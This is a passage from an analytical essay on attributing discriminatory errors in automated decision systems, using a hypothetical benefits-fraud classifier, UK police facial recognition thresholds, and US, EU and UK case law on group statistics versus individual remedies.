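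The firm responsible for a model often doesn't control it. Sharma and Molamohammadi point to a New York City law that requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year but places no duties on the vendors, who can refuse to cooperate by citing trade secrets. In one study they cite, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. An employer may be legally liable for a model that it cannot inspect and that the vendor has no duty to change.

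It seems fair to hold each firm responsible for the part of a gap it could have reduced. The data firm should answer for records it knew to be worse for group A, and the classifier's developer for a model it never tested on A. The office chose the target and the threshold, unless it left them to a supplier, and it decided to stop payments before checking the flags. Only the office combined the products and saw what happened to claimants, so it should answer to group A for the whole 6%, including errors that no single product caused, though it can recover money from its suppliers later.

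To give that answer, the office needs information that its suppliers may not want to share. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that specify who must repair what, and logs of the software version and threshold used for each decision. The office has the most power to insist on these before it buys the classifier. If it signs without them, it is partly at fault if it later cannot explain the gap.

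## Why a single error is hard to trace to its source

Suppose the benefits office did keep good records, and a claimant in group A asks which part of the pipeline cost her €3,000. She has irregular earnings and has never cheated. The classifier scored her 74 out of 100, the office flags every claim that scores above 70, and a caseworker approved the flag. To find the cause, somebody has to change one stage, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the flag disappears.

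### Testing one flag

| Test | What changes | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The threshold | Her score, or her old file and the same version of the classifier |
| Retraining | The training data | The past cases, corrected labels, the code and its random settings |
| Influence estimates | One past case at a time | The past cases and the finished model's parameters |
| Operator review | The caseworker's decision | What the caseworker saw, did and wrote |

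Rerunning her case with a different threshold takes little effort. With a threshold of 75, the office would have cleared her, so the choice of 70 made a difference. If the office didn't store her score, it needs her file exactly as it stood when she was scored, because an employer may have corrected her wages since. Rerunning the case can't establish that the office should have chosen 75, because that threshold would also have let more fraud through.

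Retraining takes much more work. If the office suspects that caseworkers recorded honest mistakes by people in group A as fraud, developers can correct those labels, train the model again and rescore her file. Somebody first has to find the correct labels, which may mean reopening thousands of old cases. Training also involves chance, since developers often start a model from random values and feed it the cases in random order. A drop in her score from 74 to 66 could be due to the corrected labels or to chance. To tell which, developers have to train several models on the old labels and several on the corrected ones, and compare the two sets of scores.

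Developers may not know which past cases to suspect. They can then estimate each case's influence on her score, meaning how much the score would change if they had trained the model without that case. Retraining once for every omitted case is usually too expensive, so they approximate the answer:

change in her score ≈ (1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹∇ℓ

Here n is the number of training cases, and ∇ℓ measures how strongly the omitted case pulls on each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. H is the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the parameters would move without that pull, and ∇s measures how her score changes when they move. The approximation works well for simple models and much less well for large neural networks. It can also make a serious problem look trivial. If caseworkers wrongly recorded 300 late forms as fraud, leaving out any one of them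 may hardly change her score, even though leaving out all 300 would clear her. Developers can add up the 300 estimates, but the sum becomes less reliable as more cases are omitted.

To review the caseworker's decision, the office needs to know what was on the caseworker's screen, whether anyone phoned the claimant's employer and what reason the caseworker gave. Occasionally the evidence of a mistake is clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking after a wrong face match. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. Anyone who compared her with the footage could have caught the mistake, whatever was wrong with the software. Usually a reviewer has less evidence. A caseworker who approves 95%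 of flags in under a minute is probably not checking them properly, but that doesn't prove that a careful check would have cleared this claimant.

Several of these tests may succeed. A higher threshold, corrected labels and a phone call might each have saved her €3,000. If so, all three stages caused the loss, but the tests can't show which was at fault, because that depends on what the people at each stage should have done.

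### A hundred equally accurate models

The classifier that flagged her was one of many equally accurate models the office might have ended up with, and such models can disagree about particular people, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. A. Feder Cooper, who led the 2022 paper on accountability, later studied how much predictions depend on which model happens to result.

Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), derives a measure called self-consistency from statistical variance. It is roughly the probability that two models trained on different random samples of the same data would agree about a given person. A value near 1 means the choice of sample hardly matters for that person. A value near 0.5, about the lowest possible for a yes-or-no prediction, means the result is close to arbitrary.

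Suppose developers train 100 models on different random samples of the office's past cases, and all of them are equally accurate. Of these, 55 flag the claimant and 45 clear her. Her self-consistency is:

1 − (2 × 55 × 45)/(100 × 99) = 0.5

The 100 models form 4,950 pairs, and in exactly half of those pairs the two models disagree about her. So knowing that one model flags her barely helps predict whether another will. If 95 of the 100 models flagged a claimant, the two models would agree in about 90% of the pairs.

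The choice of model made a difference to her, because she would have kept her money if the supplier had delivered one of those 45 models. Her file explains why her case was borderline, but not why the delivered model got it wrong.

The 55 is a count of the models that flag her. It doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that the choice of model, or anything else, caused the flag, because the office's model flags her every time. The count also doesn't show that the supplier chose badly. The other models are no more accurate, so each of the 45 that would have cleared her makes its own mistakes about other people, who could complain if the supplier had chosen that model, as she does now.

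The count also doesn't measure the effect of faults that all 100 models share. They have the same target, labels and threshold, so if caseworkers mislabelled late forms, every model may have learned from the mistake. Developers could correct the labels and train another 100 models. If only 20 of those flag her, the bad labels raised her chance of a flag from 20% to 55%. But she wants to know about the one model that the office used. If the supplier recorded the sample and random settings that produced it, developers can repeat that training run with the corrected labels and see whether the new model still flags her. Without that record, they can only compare how often the two sets of models flag her.

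Group A has more borderline claimants than group B, so its members more often lose money because of which model the supplier happened to deliver. An auditor would see the disparity between the groups, but each claimant's own flag would look like bad luck.

Cooper proposes combining many models and making no prediction when they disagree too much. In the benefits office, a caseworker would then check the claimant's file before anyone stopped her payments. She can therefore complain that the office didn't check whether its models disagreed about her, which is a stronger complaint than that the supplier should have picked one of the 45. The office could not have known beforehand that she was honest, but it could have found the disagreement. It took €3,000 from her based on a result that a model trained on another sample of the same data would have reversed almost half the time.

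### Face searches on the Police National Database

British police use of facial recognition shows how far official records can fall short of what these tests need. Police use it to search the Police National Database, which pools information from forces across the UK. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they added face searches to the database in 2013. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a shop's camera or a doorbell. Software from the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody, and returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting. Police make about 25,000 such searches a month.

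The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes a test with pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the database included a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match above the threshold was false. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one such match.

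| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, white subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men, so the figure of 5.5% is accurate for neither group. The gaps at 0.85 were too small to be statistically significant.

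These rates differ from the benefits office's because they classify searches by the group of the person in the submitted picture, while a false match hurts somebody else, whose custody photograph happens to look similar. The laboratory notes that most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the face police searched for, so a high rate for black faces puts more black people from the database on candidate lists. But 5.5% is not the risk to any one of them, which depends on how often police search for faces like theirs and how many other people in the database look more like the suspect. The real database also holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test did, which gives strangers many more chances to resemble each other.

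### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Officials had the findings long before the public did. The policing minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), says that the laboratory gave the Home Office draft results in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of the bias that October. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, then greatly reduced the bias by ordering a higher threshold.

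The council reversed the order the following month, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had reduced the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

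The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using by December 2025, but the published figures suggest it was about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the error rates for white, Asian and black subjects differed widely.

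The forces' complaint is hard to judge because nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, the software still found 91.9% of the right people at a threshold of 0.90, which gives little reason to expect matches to fall by three quarters. The council's percentages fit two explanations. Pictures from street cameras may be so poor that even correct matches score low, in which case the higher threshold caused police to miss many real suspects. Or most of the lost matches may have identified the wrong people.

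The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed to have learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office meanwhile bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in testing, the algorithm found every correct match and produced no false positives for any group across a range of thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same collection of test images for this evaluation. A test with about 400 volunteers can miss rare errors, and therefore differences between groups in how often they occur. In February 2026, another minister said in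 *Biometrics* that the new algorithm was still awaiting operational tests (Hanson, 2026).

Police might have had a less biased system without changing supplier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec had released later versions with much better results. The failure to update the software was therefore another possible source of the disparity.

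### Looking for the people affected

As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from face searches of the database, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw. Wilding and Boffey also note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, the lead police and crime commissioners, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, attributed the lack of evidence of harm to individuals more to luck than to design.

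In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about allegations that facial recognition had led police to mistake men from ethnic minorities for suspects and arrest them, in one case after the laboratory's results came out. The letter, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), cites a February Guardian report about an Asian man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked how the Home Office tracked arrests that relied on a mistaken identification, and how many there had been. It requested an answer by 13 April, but no such count appears to be public.

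To trace that man's arrest, somebody would need the picture police submitted, the score of his custody photograph, the threshold in force that day, the operator's notes and a list of any other enquiries the investigator made. He might be able to identify the decision that put him under suspicion from the score and the threshold alone. If his score lay between the restored threshold and the higher one, the software would not have listed him without the reversal.

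Even a statistical argument about his ethnicity depends on the threshold. The false positive rates for Asian and white faces give an excess fraction of 99% at a threshold of 0.80 and 73% at 0.70. Either figure could be badly wrong for his case if the picture was blurrier than the laboratory's or if police search for Asian and white suspects in different circumstances. Without the operator's notes, he also can't tell whether a more careful officer would have noticed that he wasn't the person in the picture.

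The government had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate's report appeared in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on The Guardian's coverage, gives the main findings. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed other evidence before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

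This establishes that the software was biased and that some officers trusted it too much, but not how many people suffered because of both. Neither Bot Mutiny nor CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, mentions a count of people affected by the bias. According to CaraComp, a count would be difficult partly because police do not always log their use of the technology. Someone could then become a suspect without any record of why.

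In August 2026, the data-protection regulator also urged police forces to keep clear records and to check for accuracy and bias, according to Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises legislation and an independent oversight body that can enforce standards. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks which accountability mechanisms Parliament will write into the law and whether the new body will have enough resources. How easily an error can be traced will depend largely on whether police have to record the score, threshold and outcome of every search.

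### Group risk and individual harm

The police case doesn't fit Cooper and colleagues' example, in which the group's risk comes from the training data and the harm to one person comes from implementation.

A threshold is an implementation choice, because police can change it without retraining the software. Yet in the laboratory, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the false positive rate from zero to 5.5% for black subjects and to only 0.04% for white subjects. When the council ordered a higher threshold and then reversed the order, it changed the risk for everyone whose photograph was in the database, and most for the groups for which the software performed worst.

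Black women's higher risk of false matches comes from both the software's scores and the threshold. The software apparently gives higher scores to pairs of strangers when they are black women than when they are white men, perhaps because of its training images, though the laboratory did not investigate why. The threshold then determines how many of those high scores become false matches. If the software had given pairs of strangers the same range of scores in every group, a lower threshold would have raised all the error rates together.

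Police also affect the risk by choosing whose faces to search for. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly returned as the top match at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched equally often for each combination of ethnicity and sex, 37% of these people would be black women and 4% white men. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. Black women would still be heavily overrepresented, since they make up only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation. The laboratory concludes that the mix of faces police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

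Harm to one person can likewise come from the data. In 2012 the High Court ruled that police had to delete certain custody photographs, but Computer Weekly reports that the database still holds many of them illegally. A former biometrics commissioner said there were probably several million. Suppose one of these photographs produces a false match and police arrest the person in it. She can show, without knowing the threshold or the training images, that the arrest would not have happened if police had obeyed the ruling.

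It seems more useful to separate choices that apply to everyone from choices about one person. Developers choose the training images for every future search, and police chiefs set thresholds and rules for keeping photographs that apply to thousands of people. An investigator who arrests a man without checking his alibi makes a decision about him alone. But the two kinds of choice can overlap. If many investigators believe that a match is evidence, the mistake probably lies in their training, and it endangers everyone who might appear on a list.

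### Why the two are easy to confuse

Organisations mostly record errors as totals. The police chiefs knew that potential matches had fallen from 56% of searches to 14%, which was enough to start an argument about the threshold but not to identify anyone it had affected. Similarly, a benefits office that records only its monthly number of flags may notice that something has gone wrong for group A but be unable to explain any individual flag.

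Often nobody records the correct answer, either. The laboratory could count false matches because it knew who its volunteers were. In a police search, the person in the picture is unknown, and if an operator dismisses a wrong candidate, the error may go uncounted. CaraComp reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74%, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The percentage doesn't show how many searches led police to the right person. Forces' reports of no wrongful arrests were weak evidence that there had been none, because they depended on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes.

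The benefits office may also not know which claimants belong to group A, because it never asks, whether to protect their privacy or to avoid using the information unfairly. It could then trace one woman's flag to a bad wage record without discovering that the same fault was common in her group. An outside researcher who surveyed claimants might find the pattern but have no access to her file.

Even with complete records, a difference in errors between groups can be hard to trace to one stage because the stages interact. Suppose a search system wrongly lists 400 people from one group and 100 from another group of the same size. If officers arrest 1% of the people it wrongly lists, they arrest four from the first group and one from the second. If poor training leads them to arrest 10%, they arrest 40 and 10. The officers treat the two groups alike, but their poor training has increased the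 difference from 3 wrongful arrests to 30. That increase depends on both the software's unequal errors and the officers' training, so it can't be attributed entirely to either.

The same thing can happen within one file. Suppose another honest claimant scores 82, against a threshold of 70. Mislabelled past cases added 10 points to her score and a missing wage record added another 10. If the office corrects only one of these faults, she still scores 72, so an investigator who tested one stage at a time would conclude that neither fault made a difference. If the office had corrected both, the claimant would have scored 62 and kept her money.

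## How the law separates proof about a group from relief for a person

Few claimants in court could have had their files rerun through a fairer system. Without that evidence, judges have had to decide what figures about a group prove, and what each member must add to receive any money. American courts have the longest experience with these questions, mostly in cases against employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

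### When the group as a whole did well

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees contribute 14.84% more than men towards the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistics but still held the practice unlawful. Title VII protects individuals, and many women die sooner than the average man. Those women paid the higher rate without getting the longer retirement used to justify it.

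Justice Stevens wrote that fairness to a class does not justify unfairness to a member, so the department could not defend itself by saying that women as a group would draw out what they had paid in. A woman did not have to show that she would die early, which nobody could have known, but only that the department had set her contribution by her sex. The women still did not get their extra contributions back. The Court reversed the refund order because pension administrators could reasonably have thought the practice lawful, and sudden debts might have damaged pension funds on which other people depended.

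*Manhart* is of limited use to group A, because the benefits office's classifier does not use group membership. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is closer to group A's situation, because everyone took the same test. Connecticut required a written test for permanent promotion to supervisor in its welfare department. Four black employees who had been doing the job provisionally failed it and so could not be promoted permanently. The state then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones.

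| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Connecticut argued that these final results, the "bottom line", defeated the complaint. The Court disagreed, by five votes to four. An employer may not discriminate against some members of a group and make up for it by treating other members well, so the four could challenge the test, although the state could still try to show that the test was relevant to the job. By the same reasoning, the benefits office could not answer a misclassified claimant's complaint in A by giving €3,000 hardship grants to 400 other people in A. The grants would offset the group's €1.2 million in excess losses, but she would receive none of the money.

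Justice Powell objected for the dissenters that the four had used their group's results to prove their case and then called the group's results irrelevant. The majority's position seems defensible if the pass rates are evidence that the test was a barrier and the claim belongs to the people it stopped. But the pass rates don't show that any of the four would have passed a fairer test, so winning still leaves open what each of them should get.

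Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to repair such a disparity. An employer whose test worked badly for one group would have to change the test or stop using it.

### Proof in two stages

A year before *Manhart*, the Supreme Court set out how to move from statistics about a group to a remedy for an individual. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a national trucking company of keeping black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of long-distance driving, which paid better than its other driving jobs. About 9% of the company's employees belonged to one of these groups in 1971, but of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, only 8 were black and 5 had Spanish surnames. Witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination.

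At the first stage, the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice. It did not have to show that any particular person was a victim, and a court could order the company to stop on proof of the practice alone. The second stage concerned jobs and back pay for individuals. The court presumed that discrimination was the reason each unsuccessful applicant had been rejected, unless the company proved a lawful reason, such as a better-qualified rival.

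The Court reasoned that once a regular practice is proven, any single refusal is more likely to have been part of it. The company also knew better than the applicants why it had turned them down. People who never applied could get relief too, but first had to prove that they would have applied if they had not known of the discrimination. Claimants in group A who stopped claiming benefits after reading about the classifier would be in a similar position.

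A court could apply the presumption of causation to the 600 in the same way. If the benefits office could show that a fairer classifier would also have flagged 200 of them, it would pay the other 400 in full. The 9,400 would benefit from an order to repair the classifier but receive nothing at the second stage.

But *Teamsters* concerned intentional discrimination, and a gap between 6% and 2% doesn't prove that anyone at the office meant to harm group A. The Court has also resisted attempts to skip the second stage. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), lawyers for about 1.5 million women sought back pay for discrimination in pay and promotion. A lower court had suggested trying a sample of the claims and calculating everyone's award from the results. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula", because Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each woman's claim. Proportional liability would face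 much the same objection in these cases.

The women in *Dukes* had a more basic difficulty because Wal-Mart left pay and promotion to thousands of local managers, and most of the justices saw nothing that connected those managers' decisions. They recognised that a biased test given to every applicant would connect them. Software that scores people for hundreds of employers could be such a test, or each employer could use it in its own way.

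### Why common software counted as one policy

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to invite others to join his age discrimination claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine believes this was the first time an American court had done so in a case about age discrimination by AI in hiring.

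The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and did not get a recommendation. Under Lin's definition, an applicant did not get a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday's system rejected the application automatically.

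Preliminary certification means only that the court notifies people of the case so that they can opt in. To get it, Mobley had to make plausible, substantial allegations that the others were in a similar position, which is a low standard. Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

Lin found the applicants similar because of what Mobley would have to prove. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require intent, but the plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused it. Evidence about how the system works and how it affects people over 40 can prove all three. Lin wrote that the applicants' claims "rise and fall together" because the system has a disparate impact either for all of them or for none.

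Workday objected that employers can turn its AI features on or off and give their results as much weight as they like. Lin answered that the collective by definition excludes people the AI never assessed. She added that statistics can reveal the net effect of one policy even if the effect varies among employers, just as a company's promotion rules may disadvantage women in some regions and not in others. She accepted that Workday would not be responsible if its software merely applied criteria chosen by the employer, like a spreadsheet used to sort applicants by age.

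Many members of the collective were probably unqualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin did not think this excluded them, because the alleged injury is competing on unequal terms, not losing a particular job. People who faced unequal terms and intend to apply again may seek an order to stop the practice without proving that they would have been hired. To claim damages, they may have to show that they were qualified. She suggested that a trial could first settle liability and any order against Workday for the group, then damages for each person.

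This is the order of proof in *Teamsters*, except that intent need not be proved. It also comes close to giving a legal claim to everyone a biased system put at a disadvantage, whether or not the disadvantage changed the result. But the claim is only to have the system changed, and applicants the system recommended are outside the collective even if they faced the same risk.

### The evidence the applicants could not get

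The case has since broadened, but the applicants have struggled to get the data they need. In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument, so an older applicant's rights may depend on where she sues. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

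In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law by applicants living in other states, because Workday allegedly ran its screening from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also let a disability claim proceed, in which the applicants say the software treats signs such as gaps in employment as proxies for disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

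Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's May 2026 ruling may matter most for proof. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe it in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' records of applicants. Workday's contracts allow it to release these records under a court order, and a year earlier Lin had treated that as a sign that Workday could probably identify people for the collective. Beeler held that the same clause did not give Workday the legal control required for a court to order it to produce the records.

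Some customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class status for claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. These gaps may seriously weaken the applicants' case, but they exist partly because the applicants did not have the records.

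Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. According to HR Dive, an outside administrator uses Workday's list of employers that turned on the AI features to decide who may opt in. But an applicant to one of those employers was not necessarily scored. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to using rejections as proof, though it does little to show whether the scores were biased. Two companies built the three features in dispute, which Workday treats as further evidence that it had no single policy. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

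### Group claims without federal help

Workday's opponents also lost the support of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The commission had backed Mobley when Workday tried a second time to have his case dismissed. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The commission's guidance on algorithms in hiring had also disappeared from its website.

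Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Applicants may sue under Title VII themselves, so the order did not end Mobley's case. The order mainly affects people who cannot afford a case of this size. A federal agency can investigate an employer before anyone sues, but private applicants have to find lawyers willing to spend years arguing over access to data. States can still enforce their own laws.

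People who claim public benefits are in a worse position than job applicants. Title VI of the same 1964 Act forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and federal regulations extended the ban to disparate impact. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and the president has now told them to stop. If the benefits office were American and A were a racial group, A's members would probably have to prove intentional discrimination to have a claim under Title VI.

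### False flags that reached nobody

Applicants in *Mobley* are in the collective only if their result reached an employer or led to an automatic rejection. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for damages in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a product that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and flagged anyone with a similar name as a potential match. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing such a flag.

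Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged. During the seven months covered by the case, TransUnion sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The flags on the other 6,332 stayed in its files. A jury awarded each person the same amount, more than $7,300. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could recover damages for TransUnion's failure to take reasonable care to ensure accuracy.

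Federal courts may hear a claim for damages only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm. Justice Kavanaugh compared the flags to defamation. A false report that a person may be a terrorist harms her when somebody else reads it, but not if it stays unsent, like an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might have sent the other reports was not enough either. Kavanaugh reasoned that a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver would ordinarily have no case if the driver never hit her. He accepted that people facing a serious and imminent risk may ask a court to prevent the harm, but that is a different remedy with its own requirements.

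Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought it was enough that TransUnion had broken a duty to each consumer that Congress had imposed. He also doubted that the danger was speculative, because the company's business was selling these reports and it had sent out reports on 23% of the class in seven months.

The 6,332 had actually been misclassified, so the ruling excludes more people than a rule that denied damages only to those at risk of misclassification. If caseworkers at the benefits office had caught 150 of the 600 wrong flags before stopping any payments, those 150 people would be in the same position as the 6,332. The other 450 lost money and could easily show harm. The classifier was right about the 9,400, so they would have an even weaker claim to damages than the 150.

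EU law sets a different condition for compensation. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies, and one man was upset to learn that it had linked him with a particular party. The postal service had not passed the prediction on to anyone. He claimed €1,000 under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach of the regulation entitles a person to compensation only if it caused damage. But the damage can be emotional, and national courts cannot require it to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Some of the 6,332 might have recovered something under that rule if they had learned of the flag and could prove their distress.

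### Liability for negligence without harm

American courts take the same view of risk in negligence cases. A railway had exposed Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter, to asbestos for three years. He feared cancer but had no symptoms, and sued for his distress and the cost of medical check-ups. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected both claims. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, point out that he also could not have used negligence law to get an order stopping the exposure while it was happening, because negligence without harm is not a ground for suing.

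Courts have sometimes avoided this problem by identifying a different harm, such as anxiety, or by treating the risk as a harm in itself. Adar and Perry want a more direct solution that would let people sue over any foreseeable and unreasonable risk that someone else imposes on them, whether or not it leads to an injury.

Adar and Perry argue that the present law is inconsistent. It imposes a duty not to act carelessly towards others, yet people who break that duty face no legal consequences if, by luck, no one is hurt. They also argue that careless conduct wrongs the person it endangers whatever happens afterwards, so a law that offers her nothing is unfair. Their last argument is economic. Courts now discourage careless conduct by making some people pay for injuries after the event, in the hope that others will take notice. It would be simpler, they say, to let those in danger act before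 anyone gets hurt.

The proposed remedies include injunctions, nominal damages, punitive damages, payment of the wrongdoer's profits and damages based on the size of the risk. An injunction best suits the 10,000 honest claimants in A. They could have asked a court to suspend the classifier before its next run, arguing that the office was exposing them to unreasonable risk. Honest claimants in B could have done the same if their 2% risk was also unreasonable, because the proposal does not depend on a difference between groups.

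The main practical objection is that there would be too many claims. In *Buckley*, the Court worried that a flood of minor cases would use up money needed for people with serious injuries, and noted that tens of millions of Americans may have been exposed to harmful substances. Defendants might also become too cautious. Adar and Perry discuss these dangers of excessive liability and expense, along with the more theoretical objection that nobody owes redress to a person they have not harmed.

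The objection is much stronger against damages than against injunctions. If 10,000 people could each sue the benefits office for a risk worth €180, the legal costs might well exceed the sums at stake, and the 600 who lost €3,000 would have to compete with the others for the office's money. One order to stop using the classifier would protect everybody, however many claimants asked for it. But the proposal would not cover the office without another change in the law, because negligence mainly protects people from physical injury and usually not from purely financial loss. In federal courts, *TransUnion* would still prevent anyone from recovering damages for the risk alone.

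### A British duty to check for bias

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice in Cardiff when South Wales Police were using live facial recognition. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. Bridges was not on the list and did not claim that the software had mistaken him for someone who was. He still won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

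Two of the grounds concerned privacy. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras, and the police had not properly assessed the effect on people's data rights. The third concerned the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never tried to find out, either themselves or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex.

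The court held that the police could breach the duty by failing to investigate whether the software was biased, whatever an investigation would have shown, because the duty concerns how a public body makes decisions. It did not find that the software was biased. The police could not leave the matter to the manufacturer, which kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. An officer had compared false matches by race and sex, but he could not tell whether error rates differed because he did not know how many people of each race and sex the cameras had scanned. The police had automatically deleted the data of everyone who did not match, which protected privacy but removed the totals needed to calculate those rates.

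Bridges obtained a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. No one received damages for bias, and the police did not have to stop using facial recognition permanently. This is close to the legal remedy that the exposed members of group A can most easily justify seeking. They could require the office to examine its error rates without showing that it had misclassified any of them, or even that the rates were unequal. But an office that investigated properly, found the 6% and the 2%, and seriously considered the gap might satisfy this duty and still keep using the classifier.

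### Explanations and complaints in the European Union

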